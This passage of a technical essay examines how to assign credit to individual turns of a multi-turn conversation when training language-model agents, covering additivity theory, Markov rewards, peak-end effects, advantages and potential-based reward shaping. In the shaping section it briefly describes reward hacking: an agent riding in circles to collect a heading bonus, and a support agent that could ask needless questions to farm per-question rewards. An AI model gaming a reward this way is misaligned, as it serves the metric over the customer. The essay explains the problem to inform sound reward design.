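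I find the defence convincing, but it makes the usefulness of the credits depend on how close the outcome is to additive, which the axioms cannot guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then evaluating the model directly as often as necessary. To test whether a turn was superfluous, one would run the conversation without it and compare the outcomes.

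## When is the worth of a conversation a sum over its turns?

Whether an outcome is close to additive depends on the task and on who scores it. Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent comparisons, has an exact test for additivity. The test also covers turns that can take many forms, unlike those in the support example, which could only be present or absent.

### Trade-offs that ignore the rest

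Suppose a customer can rank whole conversations of n turns from worst to best. Write x for a conversation and xᵢ for the agent's response in turn i. The ranking has an additive form if we can give every possible response in every position a number Vᵢ(xᵢ), so that better conversations always have larger sums:

$$V(x) = V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + \dots + V_n(x_n)$$

The central condition is independence between turns. If two conversations share a turn, replacing it in both with the same alternative must never change which conversation is better. Replacing several shared turns one at a time shows that trade-offs among any group of turns cannot depend on the other turns. Every sum meets this condition because a shared turn adds the same number to both totals.

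The converse is harder to prove. Suppose that responses vary continuously and that at least three turns can affect the ranking. Then a continuous additive form exists if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and independent between turns. The sum is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Gérard Debreu proved the converse in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published an algebraic version in 1971. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) connects the two approaches.

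With only two turns, independence requires only that a better response in one turn is better whatever happens in the other. Suppose each turn has a quality score, and the conversation is worth the sum of the two scores plus the smaller one. Conversations scored (0, 2) and (1, 0.5) are then both worth 2, while (1, 4) and (2, 2) are both worth 6. If an additive form existed, we could add these two equalities, cancel V₁(1) and V₂(2), and conclude that (0, 4) and (2, 0.5) rank equally, but they are worth 4 and 3. For two turns, the theorem therefore also needs the Thomsen condition, which requires this kind of cancellation always to work.

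Responses in a conversation are discrete, so the assumption of continuity fails. Wakker notes that for finite sets of options, the exact conditions form an infinite series, so there is no straightforward way to test them. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, find the same difficulty in games where a player's payoff may be a sum over opponents. Under their continuity assumptions, four comparisons are always enough to show that a payoff is not such a sum, but without those assumptions the number of comparisons needed can be arbitrarily large.

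A test based on gambles avoids the problem. Peter Fishburn's 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* puts no restriction on what the components are, but it assumes that people judge a gamble by its expected utility. In the support example, suppose one coin flip leads to a conversation with either both the question and the fix or neither, and another leads to a conversation with only the question or only the fix. Each turn occurs half the time under both coins, so they would be equally good if the outcome were additive. Their expected outcomes are 0.45 and 0.2, and the difference of 0.25 is half of the interaction.

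An outcome can fail to be additive even when some sum ranks conversations correctly. Here, the outcomes 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 are in the same order as the sums 0, 1, 2 and 3, which come from counting 1 for the question and 2 for the fix. Training maximises an expected outcome, so the test with gambles is the relevant one.

### An apology after an error

Suppose an agent's first answer is wrong or right, its second turn may include an apology, and its third gives a brief or a full explanation. The chances that the customer leaves satisfied are:

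| First answer | No apology, brief | Apology, brief | No apology, full | Apology, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

An apology always helps here, and so does a full explanation. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls such preferences weakly separable, because the better option in one position never depends on the other positions. A sum requires strong separability, which also covers comparisons that differ in several positions, and these preferences lack it. After a wrong answer, an apology with a brief explanation is worth 0.5, and a full explanation without an apology is worth 0.3. After a right answer, the values are 0.75 and 0.8, so the order reverses. No sum can reproduce both comparisons, because the first answer would add the same amount to each side.

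A smaller interaction might not be detectable from the ranking. If an apology after a right answer added 0.15 instead of 0.05, the reversal would disappear and a sum could rank all eight conversations correctly. The outcome would still not be additive, because the apology would be worth twice as much after an error.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that such failures may also arise because we have described the conversation by the wrong attributes. Perhaps the customer minds only when an error goes unacknowledged, and doesn't care about apologies in themselves. That seems a better description, but whether an error goes unacknowledged depends on two turns. The new attribute also violates the theorem's assumption that all attributes combine freely, since an error can't go unacknowledged if none was made.

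### Goals that no sum of rewards can express

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards that may depend on both the agent's action and the state (a description of the current situation). A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step, not on how the agent got there. A sum of Markov rewards is more flexible than a sum of single-turn terms because the state can include information about earlier turns. For instance, an angry message from the customer may be enough to show that an apology is due.

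The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by goals. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that Markov rewards cannot express some goals. One example is to keep walking across a grid in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

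Another of their examples has a close equivalent in conversation. An agent may address a French customer as "tu" or "vous" but must not switch, and the state records only whether this is the first or the second turn. If a Markov reward makes both consistent policies optimal, then "tu" and "vous" are both optimal choices in each turn, so using "tu" and then "vous" is optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make only the consistent policies optimal.

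Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common, at least in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, and checked whether some Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three ways of ranking policies.

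Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a sum of rewards requires. They start from preferences over gambles whose prizes are whole histories. Four of their axioms are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which is better. (This concerns probabilities, unlike independence between turns.)
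- Continuity: a gamble ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of them.

These axioms guarantee a utility u for each history, with expected utility matching the preferences. They also guarantee a reward for each step, as long as the reward may depend on the whole history. We can set each step's reward to the change in utility it brings, which again assigns credit by order of appearance. Calculating this reward may require remembering everything that came before.

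A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If we put a step t in front of a history h, the axiom makes the utility of the result

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An early step may add a fixed amount and may make everything after it matter less, but it must shrink all later differences by the same factor.

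The apology breaks this rule. It adds 0.3 after a wrong answer and 0.05 after a right one, so the discount after a wrong answer would have to be six times the discount after a right one. The full explanation adds 0.1 in both cases, so the two discounts would have to be equal. No choice of rewards and discounts meets both conditions, unless something in the later steps, such as a complaint, shows that the first answer was wrong.

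*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a sum without discounts requires a further additivity axiom, and Bowling and colleagues prove that this amounts to setting every γ(t) to 1. Under that axiom, if a coin decides between two continuations, it cannot matter which of them follows an error. But if one continuation contains an apology, customers presumably care whether it follows the error.

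*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the theorem also rests on assumptions linking rewards to preferences, and that others are possible. Some goals fail even the classical axioms. For example, a company may want to solve as many problems as possible while keeping average refunds within a budget. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can violate both independence and continuity, and in such cases even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express the goal.

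### Putting the history into the state

When a reward depends on the past, we can usually make it Markov by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has ordered it. If the state omits earlier orders, the robot may learn always to make coffee or never to make it, depending on how common orders are and how much effort coffee takes. Recording in the state whether an order is outstanding solves the problem. Gaon and Brafman's algorithms learn what to record by finding a small finite-state machine that distinguishes rewarded histories from unrewarded ones.

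In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, Rens and Raskin (2020) use a similar machine in a treasure hunt. An agent that visits a jeweller earns 60 if it has just found the map, which it can sell, 0 if it has just sold the map to another jeweller, and 35 if it arrives with treasure. They combine the machine's memory with the ordinary state and prove that this leaves each strategy's expected value unchanged. Standard methods for Markov rewards then apply.

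For the apology, we only need to record whether there is an unacknowledged error. The reward for an apology is then 0.3 if there is such an error and 0.05 otherwise. An apology no longer has a single reward, but we can still learn something useful about apologies in general from the two.

The more history a reward depends on, the more numbers it takes to define. With ten kinds of turn, a reward that ignores history needs ten numbers, and one that also depends on the error flag needs twenty. If the reward for the tenth turn can depend on all ten turns, it needs ten billion, even if we ignore what the customer says. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

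If the state contains the full transcript, any outcome can be written as a sum of rewards, since we can assign all of it to the last turn. Such a reward doesn't measure the value of an earlier turn, such as an apology. Language models usually read the whole transcript, so this solution needs no extra input. A reward model still has to generalise to transcripts it has never seen, which is easier when a short summary of the past is enough to determine the reward.

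### How people judge whole episodes

A person's rating of a conversation depends on how people sum up an experience. Much of the classic evidence concerns pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. About two-thirds chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

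Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, found a similar pattern in 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients having kidney stones broken up. Patients reported their pain throughout the procedure and later judged the pain as a whole. Their judgements closely followed the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. Duration made little difference, even though the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes. Psychologists call these patterns the peak-end rule and duration neglect.

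A sum can give the ending more weight if all conversations have the same length, because Vₙ can have a wider range than the other terms. A sum cannot account for the influence of the peak, because the effect of a bad turn then depends on whether another turn was worse. Duration neglect is also incompatible with a sum of fixed turn values. If ratings behave like averages, for example, an extra mediocre turn raises the rating of a bad conversation and lowers the rating of a good one.

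Later evidence supports the peak-end rule, but a plain average of all moments predicts overall evaluations about as well. *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of about 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall evaluations. Duration had almost no effect. For conversations of similar length, the sum is roughly proportional to the average, so a sum might predict ratings fairly well even if people remember peaks and endings best.

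Web searches are closer to conversations than medical procedures are. In *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2019) asked people in a laboratory to rate each query and then the whole session. Satisfaction with the session correlated most strongly with satisfaction with the last query. The rating of a single query also depended on the other queries in the session. This complicates testing additivity by summing people's ratings of turns, because a rating given in context may already include interactions between turns. For example, a user might rate an apology highly because it followed an error.

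All of this matters only when the outcome is a person's judgement. If a program checks whether the phone works, the moments the customer remembers don't affect the result.

### One task over several turns

For tasks with checkable answers, some of the best evidence that early turns affect later ones comes from splitting a task into pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took instructions from existing tests of programming, mathematics and other skills, and divided each one into "shards" that together contain the same information. For example, they split a maths problem about making snowballs into five short messages. The first contained only the question of how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight.

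A simulated user then revealed at most one shard per turn. The model could answer at any point, and a correct answer ended the conversation, so a model often had several attempts. For comparison, Laban and colleagues also gave models either the original instruction or, to check whether rewording had made the task harder, all the shards at once as a list. They tested 15 models on six tasks in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

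Laban and colleagues found that average performance was 90% when models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 39%, which is more than these averages imply. Performance dropped for every model, even in conversations of two turns. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. The researchers found that models guessed at missing details, proposed complete solutions too early, and then relied too heavily on those solutions.

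The drop alone doesn't prove that turns interact, because long conversations would also go worse if every additional turn carried the same fixed risk of a mistake. A better test is to change the model's earlier replies and see whether its later ones improve. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) did this by removing the model's past replies from the transcript, and performance on the maths problems partly recovered. In some cases, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer. In another, flawed reasoning led it to conclude that the problem was impossible.

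This is good evidence of interaction, because a wrong early answer can hurt the final result only through what the model does next. It does not show which replies caused the harm, since the experiment removed all of them together. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes individual turns instead, and traces the sensitivity to particular turns in particular trajectories. All five models in that study did worse when information arrived gradually, but the size of the loss depended on both the model and the task, with relatively large losses in writing database queries and choosing software actions. It would therefore be a mistake to assume one typical level of interaction for all conversations.

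Users also change their minds, which can make good early work useless. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested conversations in which users added details, revised earlier ones or switched to a different request. Accuracy was up to roughly 30% lower than when models received a single complete request. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, tested with two to six such changes, struggled more as the changes became more complex. In these conversations, the value of an early response depends on what the user says later.

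Some of the loss is a weakness of current models rather than a property of the tasks. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, found drops of up to 65% and greatly reduced them by training a model to keep a short, continually updated memory in place of the growing transcript. The training used only school maths problems, but the models also improved on harder maths and on questions about long documents. When both had access to the full history, the trained models beat models that used it. A short summary can evidently keep most of the information these tasks require, which is encouraging for rewards that depend on a small state. However, the memory was trained to keep what is needed to solve a task, and a reward for individual turns may need other information.

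We can attribute the remaining drop to the turns themselves only by comparison with the control that presents the shards in a single list. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies the same design to answering questions from retrieved documents, requires performance on that list to be at least 80% of performance on the original question. Even then, rewording could account for part of a modest drop.

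### Looking for one decisive error

Other researchers study which step was to blame when a task fails. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that the agents keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones to be correct. If a log contains several decisive mistakes, they label only the earliest.

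That rule determines who gets the blame for a joint failure. Suppose an agent copies a wrong address at step 3 and another agent skips a check at step 7 that would have caught it. Correcting either step would save the task, so both errors are decisive, but the rule selects only step 3. Now suppose that steps 3 and 7 each contain an independent, fatal error. The task would still fail if only one were corrected, so leave-one-out credit would assign no blame to either. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition again selects step 3, because it assumes that everything after the correction goes right.

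A single label therefore doesn't show that a failure had a single cause. Three of the human experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on the logs and were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels. They noted that several agents often made mistakes in the same log and that the severity of a mistake could be subjective. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels look more definite than the original judgements.

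Language models did much worse at the same task. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. The models' limits in 2025 may explain part of this. The labels may explain another part, because a model that names the skipped check at step 7 is marked wrong even though correcting that step would also have saved the task.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compares where decisive errors occur in different systems. In two hand-designed systems, they cluster in the early steps, where a central agent plans and assigns the work. In a system that assembles a new team of agents for each task, they are spread throughout the log. Later errors also tend to leave clearer evidence, such as a mismatch with a web page. If early plans often decide whether later work can succeed, the value of that work depends on the plan, and giving each step a fixed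 value will describe the task poorly. Counting how many separate corrections would have saved each failed task would measure this dependence more directly than identifying a single decisive error.

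## What does reinforcement learning require of credits?

When a turn's value depends on the turns around it, assigning each turn a fixed value can't reproduce the outcome. The policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models, doesn't need these fixed values and doesn't divide the outcome among the turns.

### The whole outcome for every turn

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters θ raises the expected outcome fastest. Let P(τ) be the probability that the policy produces the trajectory τ, and R(τ) the outcome. The expected outcome is

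$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Only P depends on θ. The gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P(\tau)$$

P(τ) is a product of the policy's probability for each response and the customer's probability for each reply. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the customer's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. Write aₜ for the response in turn t, hₜ for the history before it and π for the policy's probabilities. Then

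$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\;\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

The sum over turns comes from the probabilities, so the derivation doesn't require the outcome to be additive. R appears in full in every term, so each turn in a successful ten-turn conversation gets a weight of 1, not 0.1.

We can make the estimate less noisy without changing its average. If some rewards arrive during the conversation, we can leave out those that came before turn t, because the response in turn t didn't affect them. The rewards that remain add up to the return-to-go, Gₜ. We can also subtract a baseline b(hₜ), which may be any number that doesn't depend on the response. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so the policy can't raise them all at once, and a weight that is the same for every response has no effect on average. The result is

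$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(h_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the support agent asks its question with probability p and gives a fix with probability q, whether or not it has asked. Its expected outcome is 0.1p + 0.3q + 0.5pq, which rises at a rate of 0.1 + 0.5q as p increases and 0.3 + 0.5p as q increases. When p and q are both 1/2, these rates are 0.35 and 0.55, which equal the Shapley values. When the agent almost always does both, the rates are close to the leave-one-out credits of 0.6 and 0.8, so they sum to more than the outcome.

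### Comparing a response with its alternatives

GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline, so every turn gets the same trajectory-level signal, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *VETTA*. A more precise baseline is the policy's expected outcome from the start of the turn. A response's advantage is the expected outcome after the response minus this baseline.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show what the trajectory-level signal contains besides the advantage. For any turn, a conversation's outcome minus the average outcome is the sum of:

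- the outcome minus what the policy could expect after the turn, which reflects later events
- the turn's advantage
- what the policy could expect before the turn minus the average outcome, which reflects earlier events

The other parts can outweigh the advantage and reverse its sign. The agent that asks half the time and fixes half the time has an average outcome of (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.9)/4 = 0.325. If it skips the question and then guesses at a fix, the guess raises the expected outcome from 0.15 to 0.3, so its advantage is +0.15. But skipping the question had already lowered the expected outcome from 0.325 to 0.15, so 0.3 is still below the overall average, and the trajectory-level signal for the guess is −0.025 on average.

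Li and colleagues call the effect of earlier events a bias. It biases the signal as an estimate of one turn's advantage, but it only adds noise to the gradient estimate and doesn't change its expected value. If the agent had neither asked nor guessed, the signal would have been −0.325. Training discourages both guessing and doing nothing, but it discourages doing nothing much more, so the probability of guessing rises. The signals for the two choices differ by 0.3, as do their advantages.

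RTPO removes this noise by comparing responses only with alternatives from the same point. It returns to a turn, generates several new responses there, runs each one to the end, and subtracts their average outcome. It trains the last turn first and works backwards, so the continuations come from a policy that has already improved at the later turns. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model with a calculator and web search averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.7 with GRPO.

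That difference is not all due to credit, because RTPO also trains the model on the same context it had when it produced the response. When Li and colleagues gave every method the full history, RTPO solved an average of 79.1% of problems across four maths tests, compared with 78.2% for the best of three other methods with finer-grained credit. A few problems could account for a gap of that size, and the comparison did not include GRPO.

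Chen and colleagues avoid the extra conversations by training a critic, a second model that predicts the outcome from each point. VETTA's critic makes one prediction before each response and another before each token (a word or part of a word) within it. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with sparse rewards, GRPO solved 28.7% of levels, Turn-PPO, an earlier method with a single advantage per response, solved 78.1%, and VETTA solved 84.9%. On simulated science tasks, GRPO scored 38.1%, Turn-PPO 50.7% and VETTA 52.2%. Most of the improvement over GRPO seems to come from judging responses separately, though methods with a critic also differ from GRPO in other ways.

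VETTA requires the adjustments for the tokens in a response to average zero, so they can move credit within the response but can't change its average credit. On a simulated shopping site, success was 72.8% with this constraint and 55.0% when the researchers simply added the token and response credits. This constraint on a sum helped by keeping one estimate from overriding the other. But VETTA doesn't require its credits for whole responses to sum to the outcome.

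### Advantages add up exactly

True advantages do obey a sum rule. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove that for every trajectory

$$R = V(\text{start}) + \sum_t A_t + \sum_t B_t$$

when later rewards are not discounted and the conversation ends. V(start) is the expected outcome at the start, Aₜ is the advantage of the response in turn t, and Bₜ is luck. Luck is the change in the expected outcome that comes from the customer or the system after the response. If two people buy lottery tickets and one wins, their choices of numbers had the same advantage and the draw accounts for the rest.

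The proof uses the same cancellation as credit by order of appearance. Each response changes the expected outcome, each reply changes it again, and all the changes together lead from the starting expectation to the final result. Here are the terms for a conversation with both the question and the fix, under three policies:

| Policy | Expected at start | Advantage of question | Advantage of fix | Sum |
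|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks half the time, fixes half the time | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Asks half the time, always fixes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always asks, always fixes | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the top row, asking raises the expected outcome from 0.325 to 0.5, and the fix then raises it to 0.9. If the agent always gives a fix, the starting expectation is the average of 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.6. Asking raises this to 0.9 because the fix is certain to follow. The fix is still essential, but its advantage is now zero because it no longer differs from what the policy does anyway.

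The 0.9 is a probability, but in the end the phone either works or doesn't. The luck terms add 0.1 if it works and subtract 0.9 if it doesn't. Without them, the advantages add up only to what the agent could expect from its own choices.

Credits that may depend on the history and the policy can therefore always sum exactly, however the turns interact. Under the half-and-half policy, a fix has an advantage of 0.4 after a question and 0.15 without one. If the outcome were additive, the advantage would be the same in both cases.

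Because the sum alone doesn't determine the credits, Pan and Schölkopf add two requirements when they train a model to predict outcomes in this way. The advantages at any point must average zero over the policy's own responses, and the luck terms must average zero over the possible replies. They prove that, under these requirements, only the true advantages and luck terms give the smallest error, as long as the data cover every possible step.

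The identity also explains why the sum of advantages is useful in training. A new policy's expected outcome equals the old policy's expected outcome plus the average sum of the old policy's advantages along conversations the new policy generates. For example, the half-and-half agent has an expected outcome of 0.325. For an agent that always asks and fixes, the half-and-half agent's advantages are 0.175 and 0.4 in every conversation, so its expected outcome is 0.325 + 0.175 + 0.4 = 0.9.

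The policy gradient needs credit estimates that are right on average, even if they don't add up in each conversation. One common estimate is the return-to-go minus the expected outcome before the turn. In the half-and-half agent's conversation with both turns, the question gets 0.9 − 0.325 = 0.575 and the fix gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. These sum to 0.975, but the outcome exceeded the expected outcome at the start by only 0.575. When the agent asks and then gives no fix, the question gets 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225. The average of 0.575 and −0.225 is 0.175, which is the question's true advantage.

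### Moving rewards without changing the goal

Preserving the total matters when a developer changes the rewards themselves. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An extra reward for heading towards the goal led the agent to ride in circles. It earned the reward during the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it turned away. Similarly, a support agent that receives a bonus for every diagnostic question could keep asking questions until the customer gives up.

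Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how close the problem is to a solution. A step from s to s′ then earns an additional

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares the potential to a landscape. The agent earns reward for climbing and pays it back on the way down, so it gains nothing overall from a loop. Single steps of a loop may still earn something, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by going round.

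If γ = 1 and the potential at the end is zero, the intermediate terms cancel. *HarnessMDP* (2026) applies this to agents that use language models and shows that the expected total changes only by the average potential at the start. This amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

In the support conversation, we could set the potential to 0.35 after the question and to zero at the start and end. The question then gets 0.35 and the fix gets 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55, which are the Shapley values. If the agent asks the question and does nothing more, its last turn gets 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25. The credits still add up to the outcome, 0.1, so the agent hasn't gained from a question it didn't use. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains conversational agents this way, giving each turn the change in potential and the last turn the outcome minus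 whatever the earlier turns received.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other reward for moving between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. An arbitrary bonus may still work if the developer knows the environment, but there is no general guarantee that it will. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for single steps can favour longer trajectories.

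Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, which presents a method for learning to redistribute rewards, prove a version that doesn't use potentials. If two processes differ only in their rewards, and every trajectory has the same total reward in both, then the same policies are optimal in both. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that also covers agents who see only part of the situation. Moving reward between steps changes neither the probability of each trajectory under a given policy nor the trajectory's total, so each policy's expected total stays the same.

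The argument still roughly holds if the credits add up only approximately. Suppose their sum differs from the true total by at most ε in every conversation. Then each policy's expected total is off by at most ε, so the policy with the highest expected sum of credits is at most 2ε worse than the best policy. If ε is 0.05, for example, it is at most 0.1 worse. An average error of 0.05 guarantees much less, because training may move the policy towards conversations where the error is large.

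The theorem is about which policy has the highest expected total. It doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find that policy, and some algorithms change the rewards again before using them. *TACO* (2026), for example, trains agents with a reward that has the potential-based form, but GRPO then normalises that reward, so the paper treats the theorem as an argument for the reward's form, not as a guarantee for the full method.

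### When a turn counts only its own credit

All of these guarantees assume that training counts later rewards. Suppose that asking a question carries a penalty of 0.4, perhaps because customers dislike delay, and that training subtracts it from the reward for the turn with the question. The agent always gives a fix. The total reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it asks the question and 0.3 if it doesn't. Asking is right because it adds 0.6, which is more than the penalty.

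If the question's return-to-go includes the fix's credit, every exact split leads to the same decision. Asking yields 0.35 − 0.4 + 0.55 = 0.5 with Shapley credits and 0.45 − 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.5 with equal shares. Skipping the question yields 0.3 in both cases, so the agent learns to ask.

Under single-turn optimisation, the agent learns from each turn's own credit and ignores the rest. If a skipped question earns zero, the split determines what the agent learns:

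| Rule | Question's credit | Credit minus cost | Agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | 0.1 | −0.3 | skip |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | −0.05 | skip |
| Equal shares | 0.45 | +0.05 | ask |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | +0.2 | ask |

Credits add up to the total under each of the first three rules, but two of those rules train the wrong behaviour. Equal shares happen to train the right behaviour in this case, but wouldn't if the penalty for asking were 0.5. Including the penalty in the coalition values before computing the Shapley value wouldn't help, because the additivity axiom guarantees the same result of −0.05.

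When a fix follows a question half the time, the question adds exactly 0.35, so the Shapley credit of 0.35 is correct for that policy. The true policy gradient would also discourage a question with a penalty of 0.4. But the gradient changes as the policy does. Once the agent gives a fix more than 60% of the time, a question adds more than 0.4 and the gradient starts to favour asking, so the agent can learn to ask as long as it still does so occasionally. The Shapley credit stays at 0.35 however often a fix follows.

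Some credits make single-turn optimisation safe and still sum to the total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal when the expected future reward is always zero, and they show that each step must then earn the change in the expected outcome since the previous step. For an agent that always gives a fix, the credits before costs are:

| Conversation | First turn | Second turn | Sum |
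|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then fix | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question, no fix | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| No question, fix | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| No question, no fix | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking beats not asking by 0.6, and after a question, fixing beats not fixing by 0.8. These differences sum to 1.4, yet both are correct and each conversation's credits still sum to its outcome. This is possible because the table also gives credit for leaving a turn out. Requiring credits to sum to the outcome limits the total credit within one conversation, whereas learning depends on comparisons between conversations.

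These credits are right only for a particular policy, so they need updating as the policy improves. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of trajectories that pass through the same state, and uses the change in potential directly as a turn's advantage. The shaping theorem doesn't by itself justify this, since it assumes that later rewards count. The method's accuracy depends on how closely the potentials match the current policy's expected return.

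Return-to-go can also fail if credits depend on later events. Suppose a program computes Shapley credits after the conversation ends. A question gets 0.1 if no fix follows and 0.35 if one does, and the fix itself gets 0.55. Adding the fix therefore raises the total by 0.8, but the fix's return-to-go leaves out the 0.25 that goes to the question, because the question came earlier. If giving a fix carried a penalty of 0.6, training on the return-to-go would discourage it, even though it adds 0.8. We can avoid this error by using the full total for every turn, or by finalizing each turn's credit before the next response.

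### Turns as members of a team

Economists call the problem with single-turn optimisation free riding. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström studied workers whose employer can see their joint output but not each person's effort. He showed that when effort varies continuously, no rule that always pays out exactly the output will lead self-interested workers to put in the right amount of effort. A worker makes the right choice only if their pay rises by the full value of what they add, and the workers can't all receive that if their pay must sum to the output.

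Suppose one worker asks the question and another gives the fix, and each puts in effort worth 0.4. Together they gain 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is better than if only one of them worked or neither did. Asking raises the output by 0.6, so if the first worker gets a fixed share k of the output, asking is worthwhile only if 0.6k is at least 0.4, which requires a share of at least two-thirds. Fixing raises the output by 0.8, so the second worker needs a share of at least half. These shares add up to more than the whole output, so no division of it satisfies both workers. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who can absorb the difference between total pay and output, so that the two no longer have to be equal.

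David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied similar questions for groups of computer programs that learn separately, where money is no obstacle. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form of their solution, now usually called a difference reward:

$$U_i(z) = G(z) - D(z_{-i})$$

Here z is everything the agents do, G(z) is the group's score, and D can depend only on what the agents other than i do. Since agent i can't affect D, it can raise its own reward only by raising the group's score. In the Wonderful Life Utility, D is the score the group would have had if agent i's action were replaced by a fixed one. If the fixed action is to do nothing, this is leave-one-out credit. It gives the question 0.6 and the fix 0.8, so each worker in the example would choose to bear the cost of 0.4.

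Giving every agent the full group score also points each one in the right direction, but one agent's contribution is hard to detect in a score that depends on all of them, just as one turn's contribution is hard to detect in GRPO's signal. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* illustrates this with agents who each choose which night to visit a bar. Subtracting the score the group would have had without the agent removes most of what the others contributed, so the size of the group matters much less. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant, the Aristocrat Utility, that compares an agent's action with its average action. The advantage makes the same kind of comparison for a turn, provided that later turns can respond to what came before.

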